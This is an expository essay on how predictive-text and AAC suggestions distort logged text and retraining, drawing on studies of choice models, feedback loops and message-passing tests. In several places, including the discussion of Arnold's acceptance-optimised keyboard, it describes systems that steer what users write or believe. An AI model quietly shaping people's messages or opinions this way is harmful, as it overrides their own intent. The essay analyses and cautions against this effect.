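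Search engines have a similar problem, and they often correct for it by dividing each click by the chance that an average user would have looked at that position in the results. Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank*, prove that this gives biased estimates when people differ in what they search for and how far down the page they look. In their example, only one person makes a certain search. That person looks at the second result 50% of the time, while the average user does so 40% of the time. Weighting by the average counts each of the person's clicks there as 2.5 when it should count as 2. Using each person's own probability removes the bias but makes the estimates less stable, so Niu and colleagues average the probabilities over the people who make each search. Their method assumes that everyone agrees about which results are relevant,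 so it doesn't suit the study of personal preferences.

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, fitted a choice model of this kind to 35 days of viewing by about 2 million Netflix users. The model included a bonus for titles that appeared prominently on the home page. To check it, they ran an experiment that randomly made some kinds of titles more prominent and others less so. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts.

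This is good evidence that a display term can separate liking from exposure when there is plenty of data. But Netflix's bonus varies by title and position and is the same for every user, as Zielnicki and colleagues acknowledge. The experiment tested predictions about titles, so the model could do well on it while misestimating the preferences of people who follow recommendations unusually often or rarely.

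The study also shows why discarding accepted text is a mistake. When Zielnicki and colleagues compared people who had been recommended a title with average users who hadn't, 51% of the difference in viewing arose because the first group was more likely to watch the title anyway. Only 7% came from the basic effect of showing a title to anyone, and the remaining 42% arose because recommendations had more effect on the people who received them. Deleting every recommended view would have removed a lot of evidence of real preferences.

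### When the choice model is wrong

A choice model can fit the data it was built on and still be wrong elsewhere. In the example, developers could describe the suggestion as multiplying the odds of praise by 2.7 or as replacing half of the intended complaints. Either way, praise rises from 60% to 80%. Suppose they also want to know what the user thinks of the bus service, but have only comments written while a suggestion of praise was visible, 60% of them favourable. Without the suggestion, the user would praise the buses 36% of the time under the first model and 20% under the second. Hiding some suggestions about buses would be a better way to choose between the models than debating which formula is right.

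The formula also implies that displaying one option reduces the probability of every other option by the same proportion. If praise goes from 50 to 73% of comments, then "it was fine" and "this made me ill" must both become 46% less common. But a person would surely give up the mild remark more readily than the complaint.

In *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options*, Krause and Oosterhuis (2025) show how much the assumption about how people choose can matter. They compare two standard models that both predict 88.1% of people will pick the better of two items. When a third item is added, the worst item's share is 9.0% in one model and 5.3% in the other. In tests on synthetic data, models that made the wrong assumption gave distorted estimates of what users liked, so Krause and Oosterhuis developed a method that learns the pattern of choice from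 the data. An earlier study, *The Relevance of Item-Co-Exposure For Exposure Bias Mitigation* (2024), found that recording the options people saw but didn't choose reduced bias. It found no significant differences between several choice models, though its dataset may have been too small to reveal any.

A single person's log will rarely be large enough to learn a pattern of choice from scratch. So for most communication aids, it makes sense to use the simple formula and, for each topic that matters, check it against messages written with the suggestions hidden.

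### Training a phrase suggester on logged suggestions

The closest published use of these methods in predictive text is Arnold and colleagues' 2017 study of phrases that people are likely to accept. Testing every new version of a keyboard on people is slow, so they wanted to use the records of an old version to estimate how well a new one would do.

They first made the old keyboard partly random. It built six-word suggestions one word at a time, picking each word at random but favouring likely ones, instead of always displaying the most likely phrases. It recorded the probability of every phrase it displayed. Seventy-four crowd workers then used it to review Chipotle, a restaurant chain that many of them knew. The keyboard made 29,958 suggestions, and the writers accepted at least one word from 7% of them.

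To score a new keyboard, Arnold and colleagues asked how much more or less often it would have displayed each of those phrases:

estimated words accepted per suggestion = (1/n) Σ δ × (new probability / old probability)

where n is the number of suggestions and δ is the number of words the writer accepted from each. If a writer accepted three words from a phrase that the new keyboard would display four times as often, those three words count as twelve. A phrase that was very unlikely on the old keyboard could have an enormous ratio, so they capped the ratio at 10 during training.

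The new keyboard had settings for how strongly it favoured likely words, long words and different parts of speech. Training adjusted these settings to raise the estimated score, and the trained keyboard favoured long words and pronouns and avoided punctuation. On reviews not used in training, it had a higher estimated score than both the old keyboard and a version with only the randomness setting.

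The improvement is an estimate, because nobody wrote with the new keyboard. Arnold and colleagues tested the method on a simulated writer who liked long words. With enough training data, this writer accepted more words than the method had predicted, probably because the cap makes the estimates conservative. Arnold and colleagues also assumed that all writers had the same preferences, although some of the 74 writers wrote nearly everything with suggestions and others used very few.

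They were trying to increase acceptance rather than recover intent. In the soup example, their score would count all 62 acceptances of praise as successes, including the 20 that replaced complaints. A keyboard trained this way could learn to suggest whatever people find easiest to accept. Arnold presents the method in his dissertation under the heading "Learning to Manipulate Content", and warns that a platform could use it to influence what people write without their knowledge.

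The simulated writer in the 2017 study was closer to a model of intent. Arnold and colleagues gave each suggestion a likelihood, p, and a desirability, D, and set the chance of accepting it proportional to p × exp(D). A writer who has already decided what to say and uses suggestions only to save effort has a D of zero. The formula is the choice model above, with ln p as the person's own preference and D as the display term. With a p of 0.6 for praise and a D of 0.98, it gives the 80% in the soup example. Arnold and colleagues used the formula to simulate a writer, but applying it in reverse to real logs would estimate what people would have said unaided.

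### Later work on text suggestions

Very little later work seems to have taken that step. Researchers have applied similar corrections to other kinds of text, mostly to make a system perform better.

- Block and Joachims (2022), in *Counterfactual Learning To Rank for Utility-Maximizing Query Autocompletion*, rank suggested searches by how useful their results turn out to be. They don't assume that people type or select the best query, which is sensible for a search engine. But someone who wants to complain about soup doesn't need a device to find a more productive remark.
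- Bhargava and Jain (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, use people's rankings of one language model's answers to estimate how they would rate another model.
- *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) learns from recorded feedback which instructions lead a language model to write sentences that a particular user will respond to.

Research on tools that complete programmers' code has more often assumed that accepted suggestions show what programmers prefer. The system in *All You Need Is Logs* (2022) learns by treating the option a programmer selected as the correct answer. *When to Show a Suggestion* (2023) trained a model to predict which suggestions programmers would accept, and found signs that ranking suggestions by these predictions favoured short ones. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022) points out that a company could raise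 its acceptance rate by splitting each suggestion in half and offering the halves in turn, without helping anyone.

No published study appears to have used a log of AAC messages, or of ordinary assisted writing, to estimate what people would have said without suggestions. The statistical methods are well established, but nobody has shown how well they work on this problem, so a developer who uses them would have to test the result.

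### Why an average doesn't settle a single message

All of these methods estimate how often a person would praise the food, but none of them show whether the person meant a particular compliment. In the example, 20 of the 62 accepted messages (32%) came from someone who wanted to complain. All 62 read "delicious, thank you", so those 20 can't be identified from the text.

Trying to correct individual messages can increase the number of wrong labels. If developers take every accepted compliment as sincere, they mislabel 20 messages. If they instead relabel 20 of the 62 accepted compliments at random as complaints, they get the correct total of 60% favourable. But on average only about six of the relabelled messages would be real complaints, and the other 14 or so would be sincere compliments. About 14 real complaints would also still be labelled as praise, so the number of wrong labels would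 rise from 20 to about 27.

When training a model, developers can avoid this by counting each accepted compliment as 68% favourable. The 62 accepted compliments then count as 42, and adding the 18 typed ones gives a total of 60. This works because training adds up many messages, but it would make no sense as a way to interpret a single compliment.

Other records can reduce the uncertainty. Suppose the user pauses for a long time before 60% of the insincere acceptances but only 20% of the sincere ones. After a long pause, the chance that the user wanted to complain rises from 32% to 59%, and after a short one it falls to 19%. These estimates are still far from certain, but they can help developers decide which messages to ask about. Developers would also need a way to learn how pauses relate to sincerity, such as private ratings of the same meals.

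The 32% figure assumes that suggestions never turned a compliment into a complaint. Comparing visible with hidden suggestions measures only the net change, which is 20 more compliments per 100 comments. Suggested praise might have replaced 25 complaints but annoyed the user into complaining 5 times when they would otherwise have been complimentary. The log would still be 80% favourable with suggestions and 60% without, but 25 of the 62 accepted messages, or 40%, would have replaced complaints.

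It may therefore be possible to estimate someone's preferences on average even when it is unclear what they meant by a particular utterance. The average is enough to decide how often a device should suggest praise, or to tell whether someone generally likes a kitchen's food. When a single message matters, as when a user tells a nurse that the new tablets are fine, the nurse has to ask the user whether they meant it.

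## Retraining the predictor on text it helped to write

Developers retrain a predictor repeatedly, and each version's suggestions shape the next log. Over these rounds an error can shrink or become permanent, depending mostly on how the device selects suggestions to show.

### One person and two opinions

The following example of a retraining loop uses invented numbers. A person comments on food and means a share p of the comments to be favourable. The model estimates that share as q. Before each comment, the device shows one suggestion, either praise or criticism. If the suggestion matches the person's opinion, they express that opinion. If it contradicts their opinion, they accept it with probability a and otherwise type what they think. Developers then retrain the model on the newest log alone, so the favourable share of that log becomes the next q.

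Let the device sample its suggestions first, which means that it shows praise in a random share q of cases. The person then swaps criticism for praise in a share (1 − p)qa of all comments, and praise for criticism in a share p(1 − q)a. The next estimate is

p + (1 − p)qa − p(1 − q)a = p + a(q − p)

Each retraining multiplies the error, q − p, by a. Unless the person accepts every contrary suggestion, the estimate returns to p.

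Now suppose the device shows only the more likely option. If q is above one half, it always shows praise, and the share of favourable comments in the log is p + (1 − p)a. For a person with p = 0.4 and a = 0.5, that share is 70%. Since this is also above one half, the next version again shows only praise.

| Retraining | Estimate with sampled suggestions | Estimate with the likelier suggestion only |
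|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 65% | 70% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 70% |
| 3 | 46% | 70% |
| 5 | 42% | 70% |

Even a model that started with the correct estimate, 40% praise, would suggest only criticism. The person would give up half of their compliments, and the log would contain 20% praise from then on. The same person can look like an enthusiast or a complainer, depending on the model's starting estimate.

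The 70% trap requires a fairly high acceptance rate. For this person, *a* must be above one in six, or the log falls below 50% favourable and the device switches to suggesting criticism. A phone typist who accepts 5% of contrary suggestions would produce a log that is 43% favourable and then one that is 38% favourable, both close to the truth. A switch user is much more likely to fall into this trap.

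*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) reports a similar difference in real models between sampling and picking the most likely output. Something like this probably also explains why the AI Glickman and Sharot trained amplified people's slight bias towards "sad".

Taori and Hashimoto trained a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to finish sentences. They started with 20,000 sentences and added 5,000 in each round, with the model writing the endings of four-fifths of the new ones. They counted quotation marks because repetitive endings tended to contain many of them. Over 13 rounds, the average count rose from 0.4 to 0.6 when the model sampled its words, and from 2.5 to 5.7 when it used beam search, which looks for the most probable ending.

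They also prove that if people write m new examples per round and the model writes k, feedback multiplies the model's initial error by at most (m + k)/m, which was five in this experiment. The proof requires a training method that roughly reproduces the frequencies in its data. Beam search doesn't guarantee this, and the error in its use of quotation marks exceeded the limit.

### Old logs and other people's text

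Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that in loops of this form, a fixed share of fresh human data in each round, however small, eventually brings a language model back to the human pattern. If developers also keep all the earlier machine-written text, and they seldom throw old logs away, the model still recovers, but far more slowly.

Keeping old data for retraining helps only if that data was good to begin with. In the sampled loop above, suppose the starting model was trained on a pool of text the same size as each new log, and developers always retrain on all the data so far. After ten retrainings the estimate is still 57%, whereas with the newest log alone it would be back at 40%. Getting down to 45% takes more than 120 retrainings instead of four.

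Many predictors also learn from a whole group of users, and then even sampling doesn't recover what each person means. Suppose half of the comments come from phone typists who intend 80% praise and accept 5% of contrary suggestions. The other half come from switch users who intend 40% praise and accept 50%. The shared estimate settles at

(0.95 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) / (0.95 + 0.5) = 66%

although the average intention is 60%. Each person counts in proportion to 1 − a, the chance that they resist a contrary suggestion, so a phone typist has nearly twice the influence of a switch user who writes just as many comments. The switch users' own log stays at 53% favourable, 13 points above what they mean. A personal model, or at least one for each access method, avoids this.

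### When the person changes too

So far the person's view, p, has stayed fixed, but the experiments with biased writing assistants suggest that it may change. We now assume that it also moves a tenth of the way towards the model's estimate in each round. The tenth is a guess, since nobody has measured such a rate over months of use. With sampled suggestions, the person's view and the model's estimate now move towards each other.

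| Retraining | Person means | Model's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 90% |
| 1 | 45% | 65% |
| 2 | 47% | 55% |
| 3 | 48% | 51% |
| Eventually | 48% | 48% |

A developer who tested the final model against the person's sincere opinion would find it accurate, partly because that opinion had moved eight points.

If the device shows only the likelier suggestion, the same rule settles only at complete agreement. The person intends half of their comments as praise after three rounds and 90% after about 36. The log is always more favourable than the person's own view, so that view keeps rising towards it.

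A series of retrainings looks as if it could expose the model's influence. Hardt shows how to work it out from two consecutive updates. In the sampled loop without drift, the estimates run 0.9, 0.65, 0.525. The second change is half the size of the first, so a is 0.5, and

p = (0.65 − 0.5 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4

Developers would have recovered the person's intention without hiding a single suggestion.

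The calculation can easily go wrong, though. With only 100 comments in each round, the estimate of a has a standard error of nearly 0.3. If the person's preference drifts, the estimates run 0.9, 0.65, 0.55, and the same formula gives an a of 0.4 and a p of 48%. That 48% is where the person's preference will end up, not where it began. Later updates shrink by the same ratio, so the drift can't be detected from the series. Hardt points out that two updates no longer identify the feedback when conditions change between rounds.

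If the device shows only the more likely suggestion, the answer is worse. The estimates are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, and the formula gives a = 0 and p = 70%. A developer would conclude that the suggestions had no effect.

### Recovering preferences from a finished table of ratings

Researchers have studied such loops in recommender systems for longer. In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2016) try to recover users' own preferences from a finished table of ratings, with no record of what the system recommended or when. If they succeed, finished data would seem to be enough to recover preferences after all.

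They treat the observed table as the sum of true ratings and ratings that the recommender brought about. Separating the two, they write, is "impossible without strong modeling assumptions", because any rating could have come from either source. They make five:

1. The recommender works from the similarity between items, which it calculates from the ratings so far, and its predictions fill gaps in the table.
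2. A probability of following a recommendation can replace the unknown record of who followed which one.
3. Each user's average rating, and the overall size of each item's ratings, are about the same in the true and observed tables.
4. A single number, α, sets the strength of the influence, which enters as α, α², α³ and so on over successive passes.
5. The influence is weak enough for these passes to add up to a finite total.

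The method then breaks the table into patterns of taste, such as a tendency to like both horror and science fiction, and measures the strength of each. (The technique is singular value decomposition.) Under the assumptions, the loop turns a true strength σ into

observed strength = σ / (1 − ασ²)

and the researchers solve this for σ. The answer depends on α. An observed strength of 0.67 comes from a true strength of 0.50 if α is 1, and from 0.56 if α is 0.5, and the table fits both. Sinha and colleagues don't estimate α from the real data. They set it to 1 throughout, because a strong assumed influence makes the recommended ratings stand out most.

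Their result is therefore compatible with the claim that finished data are insufficient, because the assumptions replace the missing record of what people saw and accepted. A developer could likewise correct the soup log by assuming a value for *a*, but the answer would depend on the value chosen.

In a simulation with 1,000 users and 100 items, where the recommender also used item similarity, the method did well at identifying which ratings followed a recommendation. Real datasets don't record this, so the researchers compared the share of ratings that seemed affected in each. The share was 4 to 5% for Jester (joke ratings made without a recommender), 27% for Netflix, and 28 to 38% for three datasets from the film site MovieLens.

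That order is plausible, but some of the other scores are harder to explain. MusicLab, an experiment on music downloads, had no such recommender, yet the method flagged 11% of ratings even when listeners couldn't see how often others had downloaded a song. It also flagged more ratings of beer and wine than of food, which surprised the researchers. The score probably picks up shared tastes unrelated to recommendations.

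NIPS 2016, which accepted the paper, published its anonymous reviews. One reviewer called the problem ill-posed, meaning that the data don't determine a single answer. The same reviewer thought the first two assumptions too strong, because popular recommenders don't work as the first describes and the second has every user follow recommendations in the same way. Two other reviewers accepted that the task needed fairly strong assumptions.

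The objection to the second assumption is even more serious for AAC, where a switch user may accept ten times as many contrary suggestions as a phone typist. One of the more sympathetic reviewers also asked whether a company that runs a recommender, and can see everything it does, lacks the information that the method is meant to work without. The makers of a communication aid can likewise log what the device displays, so they have little reason to reconstruct it from finished text.

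### Recommendations that change tastes

Sinha and colleagues assume that true ratings stay put while the recommender adds to them. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, ask what happens if tastes move too. Their recommender describes each user and each item by a list of numbers, combines the lists into a score, s, and predicts that the user will like the item with probability

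1 / (1 + exp(−s))

The simulated users like an item more often than the model predicts when the item's score is positive, and less often when the score is negative. At a moderate setting for how easily users are swayed, a user likes an item about 79% of the time when the model predicts 62%. The recommender raises the item's score to match, and the user then likes the item even more often.

Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items are varied enough, the only fixed point of this process is a user with no preferences. Any preference, however slight, grows stronger at every step. In simulations that started from the tastes of real MovieLens users, the predicted chance of liking an item moved towards 100% for items with positive scores and towards 0% for the rest.

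The earlier loop settled at 48% because the person moved only part of the way towards the estimate, whereas here the users always move past it. Kalimeris and colleagues didn't measure whether real people stop short of the estimate or move past it. They assumed a rule for how tastes change, similar to those in models of political opinion.

They also report a live test of Facebook's video recommendations on users for whom more than 25% of the videos they saw over a week had contained borderline nudity. For about 37,000 of these users, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1, and another 37,000 served as a comparison group. Over three weeks, the first group saw progressively fewer of these videos, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

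The experiment is large and randomised, but it tests the effect of demoting material, not whether exposure changes people's tastes. People see less of something when a system ranks it lower, whether or not their tastes have changed. To find out whether exposure had strengthened a taste, the researchers could have ended the demotion and compared what the two groups then chose. The rise in interactions suggests that some users had been getting more of this material than they wanted, but that could be true even if their tastes had never changed.

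Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2025), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, correct the data at every retraining rather than once at the end. Past ratings influence the next recommendations only through the recommender's current predictions about each user, so adjusting for those predictions breaks the feedback loop. In practice, the correction uses inverse-probability weighting, based on the probability that the system made each recommendation at the time.

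Ordinary weighting fails when a system never recommends the same film twice, because the chance of a second showing is zero. Krauth and colleagues fill in the missing response with the user's first rating. This works if people's responses to a recommendation stay the same over time, which Kalimeris and colleagues deny. Krauth and colleagues suggest adding time to the model of preferences, but they didn't test that version.

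All their evidence comes from simulations. In one, 3,000 users each rated 20 of 1,000 items while a recommender favoured items similar to those they had rated highly. On items chosen at random, the model's mean squared error was 2.00 without a correction, 1.90 with the best earlier method and 1.82 with theirs. In two other simulations, a model that learned from randomly chosen items still made better predictions in most cases.

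The correction also made recommendations to different users less alike in one simulation and more alike in another. In the second simulation, learning from random items also made them more alike, so uniform output doesn't by itself prove that there is a feedback loop. The same caution applies to *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), which reports a lasting loss of variety in people's messages to OpenAI's models after new versions came out. A feedback loop between people and models could explain this loss, as could a change in the mix of users and tasks.

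### What carries over to text

A text predictor, like a recommender, can record the chance of showing each option and use it at every retraining. But other parts of these methods depend on features that text doesn't have.

A recommender can compare thousands of ratings of one film because everyone rates the same item, but a predicted phrase may never appear again in the same words. Developers would therefore have to sort phrases by topic and opinion before they could apply anything like the method of Sinha and colleagues. If the sorting software misclassified phrases, for example by labeling "not bad at all" as criticism, it would add errors to the data.

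A bigger difference is that a text predictor supplies the words that later count as a person's reaction. A recommender usually only selects what people see, so someone who watches a recommended film can still give it one star. When a predictor suggests "The soup was delicious", the same sentence is both the recommendation and the review. The weights of Krauth and colleagues correct for which items people get to rate. If developers applied them to accepted compliments, they would get the right mixture of topics but still treat every compliment as sincere. Developers therefore need to compare accepted compliments with messages for which the device hid the suggestion or showed an opposing one.

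Writers can still produce text the system never suggested, and Hardt's result depends on the new information they provide when they type something other than the suggestion. Phone typists provide plenty of this information, but switch users provide very little.

A change of taste also means something different in the two settings. Someone who watches a recommended horror film learns whether they enjoy horror, so a new liking may rest on experience. A user who accepts a suggested sentence about soup learns nothing new about the soup. A change in taste after months of suggested praise therefore deserves more suspicion than one after months of watching films.

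### Comparing the safeguards

The next table uses the same person as before, who means 40% of their comments as praise. The model starts at 90%, and the device shows only the likelier suggestion. Each row changes one part of this setup. In the row on deleting accepted text, the person accepts 70% of the suggestions they agree with.

| Safeguard | Where the estimate settles |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
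| Text from before the suggestions makes up a fifth of the training data | 64% |
| Text from before the suggestions makes up four-fifths | 36% |
| Source labels, used to delete accepted text | Alternates between 29% and 53% |
| The less likely suggestion appears in a random 10% of cases | 65% |
| Suggestions sampled in proportion to the estimate | 40% |
| Praise and criticism shown together, equally easy to pick | 40% |
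| A single retraining, then none | 70% |

A frozen sample is text that developers collect before they switch the suggestions on and never replace. It is the only safeguard in the table that preserves what the person said before the system could influence them. Weinberg and colleagues gathered seven months of such text, but even their log left out remarks the speaker kept from the recorder. A frozen sample is weak as training data because it has to outweigh the newer text before it changes what the device shows.

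A frozen sample also becomes outdated. Suppose the canteen hires a better cook and the person now intends 70% of their comments as praise. If suggestions are sampled and a fifth of the training data is a frozen sample with 40% praise, the estimated share of praise settles at 60%, and the device keeps suggesting complaints about the previous cook. Developers should record when the sample was collected and let the user retire parts of it.

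Source labels mark which words came from a suggestion. Taori and Hashimoto mention that Google researchers began to watermark their translation system's output, hiding a detectable pattern in it, because they feared training on their own translations from the web. A few accepted words are probably too little text to carry such a pattern, but a communication aid can record which words the user accepted. The label is lost once the text leaves the device, for example in an email that another company later collects.

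Using the labels to delete accepted text makes the estimate swing back and forth in this example. While the device suggests praise, the remaining text is mostly complaints, so the next version suggests criticism, and then the remaining text is mostly compliments. The labels are more useful for working out how much of the training data the person typed, and for redoing a correction when a better one is available.

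Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, argue that the loop also runs "one step upstream, in people", which is a deeper problem for both old data and labels. A developer can filter out every machine-written word, or commission new text from volunteers, and still collect the opinions of people whom a model has already influenced. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno concede that the evidence of people handing over their judgement to AI is uneven. The problem is practical for AAC because someone who has used predictions since childhood may have no text written without them to freeze as training data.

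Varying the suggestions changes the feedback loop itself, but a little variety isn't enough. In the example, the device would have to show criticism more than 40% of the time before the estimate from a plain count of the log fell below one half. Choosing a smaller share of suggestions at random still helps, because developers can use them to measure the influence and correct for it at each retraining.

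Full sampling avoids this problem, but the user has to type more. Once the estimate has reached 40%, a sampled suggestion matches what the person means 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²), while always suggesting criticism would match 60% of the time. A switch user would therefore get no suitable phrase for eight more messages in every hundred. Showing praise and criticism side by side avoids most of the extra typing, although it takes longer to read.

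Limits on retraining can backfire. A single round is enough to produce the 70%. If the person's view also moves, freezing a wrong model is worse than updating it. In the drift example with sampled suggestions, if the model stays at 90%, the person would mean 73% of their comments as praise after ten rounds, and that share would keep moving towards 90%. With regular retraining, it stops at 48%. Slower updates reduced amplification in the simulations of Kalimeris and colleagues, but the proof that preferences keep growing holds for updates of any size.

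A more useful limit would let the device learn vocabulary, names and spelling freely, but change its estimate of an opinion only when private ratings or messages written with suggestions hidden support the change. When the device suggests an opinion to someone who types by switch, it should also offer an opposing phrase. This keeps one version's mistake from filling the next log, and the user keeps all the device's help while developers wait for better evidence.

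## Checking the result against evidence from outside the loop

After developers correct an estimate and retrain a model, they still need to check whether the result is right. Most of the figures available to them come from the feedback loop itself, and these can improve while the device gets worse at conveying what its user means. To check the result properly, developers need evidence that the suggestions did not help produce.

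### Why the usual figures rise with the system's influence

Keyboard developers usually report the acceptance rate, the keystrokes saved and how well the model predicts later text. Suppose a person intends 40% of their comments about food as praise, and their device always suggests "delicious, thank you". They accept the suggestion whenever they agree with it. When they disagree, they sometimes accept it anyway and otherwise type "too salty, thank you". Both phrases have 20 characters, and accepting the suggestion takes one selection.

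| Complaints replaced by praise | Acceptance rate | Keystrokes saved | Correct predictions on the new log | Messages that match what the person meant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 38% | 40% | 100% |
| Half | 70% | 67% | 70% | 70% |
| Nine in ten | 94% | 89% | 94% | 46% |

A developer who relied on the three middle columns would prefer the bottom row. The user wrote the later messages with the model's suggestions on the screen, which weakens prediction of later text as a test, even though it looks like the most rigorous of the three because the model hasn't seen those messages before. A model that always predicted a complaint, because it correctly expected more complaints than praise, would score only 30% on the log in the second row.

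Simulations avoid this influence but can't measure it. Gaines and Vertanen calculated the keystrokes that "a hypothetical perfect user" would save with five word predictions. The simulated user made no typing errors and entered existing text, such as messages that people with ALS had stored for later use. This is a fair way to compare language models on speed, but because the text was fixed in advance, the predictions couldn't change what the simulated user said.

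Corrections have a similar weakness. *X2T* (2022) describes a typing interface that infers what a user wants from inputs such as webcam images of their eyes, and treats backspaces as feedback on its accuracy. This makes sense for misread input, but the measured error rate also falls when a tired user leaves wrong phrases uncorrected. Frisch and colleagues warn more generally that a high text entry rate can hide a user's loss of autonomy.

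### Message-passing tests of facilitated communication

Researchers faced a similar problem with facilitated communication, in which a helper supports another person's hand. The messages were often fluent, and the helpers sincerely believed the other person was writing them, but researchers could not establish who was writing by reading more messages.

A message-passing test determines whether an answer came from the communicator or the helper by controlling what each person knows. The researcher shows the communicator a picture that the helper can't see and asks what it shows. A correct answer must have come from the communicator. In a stronger version, the two see different pictures without knowing it, so even a wrong answer can show whose knowledge produced it.

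Douglas Wheeler and colleagues ran such a test in New York State in 1993, with 12 people with autism and nine staff who helped them type, a technique called facilitated communication (FC). *Do Critics of FC “Presume Lack of Competence”?*, a post on a website critical of FC, says the staff believed in the technique and expected the test to support it. In 180 trials, the judges found no clearly correct response to the picture the participant had seen. Some answers instead named the picture the helper had seen.

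Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014), in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, tested all 11 children who used the technique in two schools in a Finnish city. The children had used it for one to three years. The researchers anticipated several objections, so a speech therapist whom the children knew ran the sessions at school, the helpers closed their eyes instead of sitting behind screens, and approximate spellings counted as correct.

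When the helper knew the answer, 81 of 100 responses were correct, compared with 3 of 190 when the helper didn't. Two of those three were only partly correct, and the third may have been a guess at an object from an earlier test. In one task, the child and the helper read different words, and the helper's word appeared in 35 of 72 responses. In another, the children saw a rabbit asleep in a cage, while the helpers had seen only the word "sleeps". The responses included "girl sleeps at home", and none mentioned a rabbit.

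Two of the children could write single words alone, and they did worse with a helper. One wrote on her own that a teddy in a picture was eating honey, but produced nonsense about the same picture when a helper supported her hand. The helpers wore no eye patches, so they might have peeked, but peeking would have made the technique look better than it was.

*Facilitated communication and authorship* (2014), a systematic review, concluded from the controlled research that the helpers wrote the messages. *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*, by Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues, looked for later work and found 18 papers, none of which tested authorship. Three drew on interviews conducted through facilitated communication. Such interviews can't validate the technique, because the helper may have written the answers.

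In newer variants, the helper holds up a letter board instead of the person's hand. Schlosser, Shane and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Review of Authorship in Rapid Prompting Method, Spelling to Communicate*, found no adequate test of who writes those messages. This doesn't show that the methods fail, but the reviewers recommend against using them until they have been properly tested.

Supporters of these methods argue that message-passing tests are unethical and that people fail them because the tests make them anxious. According to The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*, the psychologist Vikram Jaswal also objects that the 2026 review left out evidence from eye tracking, movement and writing style. Anxiety could lower a score, but it doesn't easily explain why the Finnish children did well whenever the helper knew the answer, or why the helper's word appeared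 in place of their own.

*Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* found traces of both the user's and the helper's style in facilitated writing. If that is right, the users weren't wholly passive. But style doesn't show whose opinions the text expresses, and *Does Linguistic Analysis Confirm the Validity of Facilitated Communication?* calls it circular to validate messages by their own peculiarities. Similarly, a personal model trained on someone's messages will reproduce their spelling and favourite phrases even if it gets their opinions wrong.

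### Adapting the test to a predictor

To test a communication aid, developers can put the language model in the helper's place. They give the user a message that the context makes unlikely and see whether it gets through. For example, a conversation partner says that the soup smells wonderful, and the device suggests praise, but the user has been given a card that reads "too salty". A listener who hasn't seen the card writes down what they understood. The device mustn't have access to the card either, so its microphone has to be off if anyone reads the card aloud.

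In some trials the card should match the suggestion, so that the user can't pass by contradicting the screen every time. In others the card should differ from what the device would suggest, and the suggestions should be hidden. These trials show how often an unlikely message fails for ordinary reasons such as typing errors. Suppose 19 of 20 unlikely messages get through with suggestions hidden, but only 12 of 20 with suggestions visible. If the listener heard the praise the device suggested in seven of those eight failures, the suggestions are probably the cause.

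Even if 20 out of 20 unlikely messages get through, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. Lowering that limit to 5% requires 59 successes in a row. At about a minute for each message like "too salty", a switch user would need about an hour.

Some devices combine the user's signal with the model's expectations, which makes unlikely messages harder to enter. Gonzalez-Navarro, Celik and colleagues (2022), in *Feedback Related Potentials for EEG-Based Typing Systems*, studied a keyboard that flashes letters one after another and infers the intended one from electrical activity in the brain. In simplified form, it calculates

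P(letter | brain signal, context) ∝ P(brain signal | letter) × P(letter | context)

Suppose that, given the context, the model assigns one letter 95 times the probability of the letter the user wants. If the evidence from each flash favours the right letter by three to one, four flashes aren't enough to overcome this (3⁴ = 81), but five are (3⁵ = 243). A device that has to decide after a fixed time could therefore select the model's top prediction before there have been enough flashes to correct it.

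In the experiment, 12 healthy people copied phrases whose target words included some the language model made likely, such as "will", and others it made unlikely, such as "paid" and "buys". This is a close precedent for the card test, although people copying phrases aren't expressing their own opinions. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, argue that an interface must keep improbable choices such as names and negation available. Negation should be tested in separate trials because losing the word "not" reverses a message.

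A user who passes the card test can override the system when they have a definite message and know that it matters. They may still not bother to do so at the end of a tiring lunch. And because the experimenter supplied the message, the test can't show that the user's unprompted opinions are their own. Someone whose view of the catering had shifted after months of suggested praise could pass every trial. Developers can get a little closer to real opinions by letting the user taste one of two soups, chosen at random, and report on it to someone who doesn't know which soup they had.

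Developers should present these checks as a test of the device, since a person who types independently does not have to prove anything. If the device blocks an unlikely message, the developers need to fix the device.

### Reviewing messages and their results

Frisch and colleagues propose several ways to evaluate AAC devices but don't report trying these methods. One is to test the devices on words that a model predicts poorly, such as names, acronyms and passwords. Participants can copy phrases that contain rare words, or compose text that they expect the system to handle badly. This is simpler than the card test and would catch many of the same faults.

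Frisch and colleagues also recommend free composition, which leaves the researcher without a correct answer to score against. Even when there is a correct answer, the standard score, word error rate, can mislead. It counts the words that someone would have to change, add or remove, as a share of the words in the intended message. If the user meant "the soup was too salty", then "the soup was not salty" has an error rate of 20%, while "I found it oversalted" has an error rate of 100%. They therefore suggest measuring similarity in meaning, including through ratings by a language model. The model may have the same biases as the predictor, so people should check some of its ratings.

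For everyday use, they suggest that users review their own logs and rate how accurate the assisted messages were and how much agency they themselves kept. Separate ratings are useful because a sentence can be accurate even if the user felt rushed into it. The ratings will probably be too generous, because the writers studied by Röttger and colleagues readily approved text that exaggerated their views.

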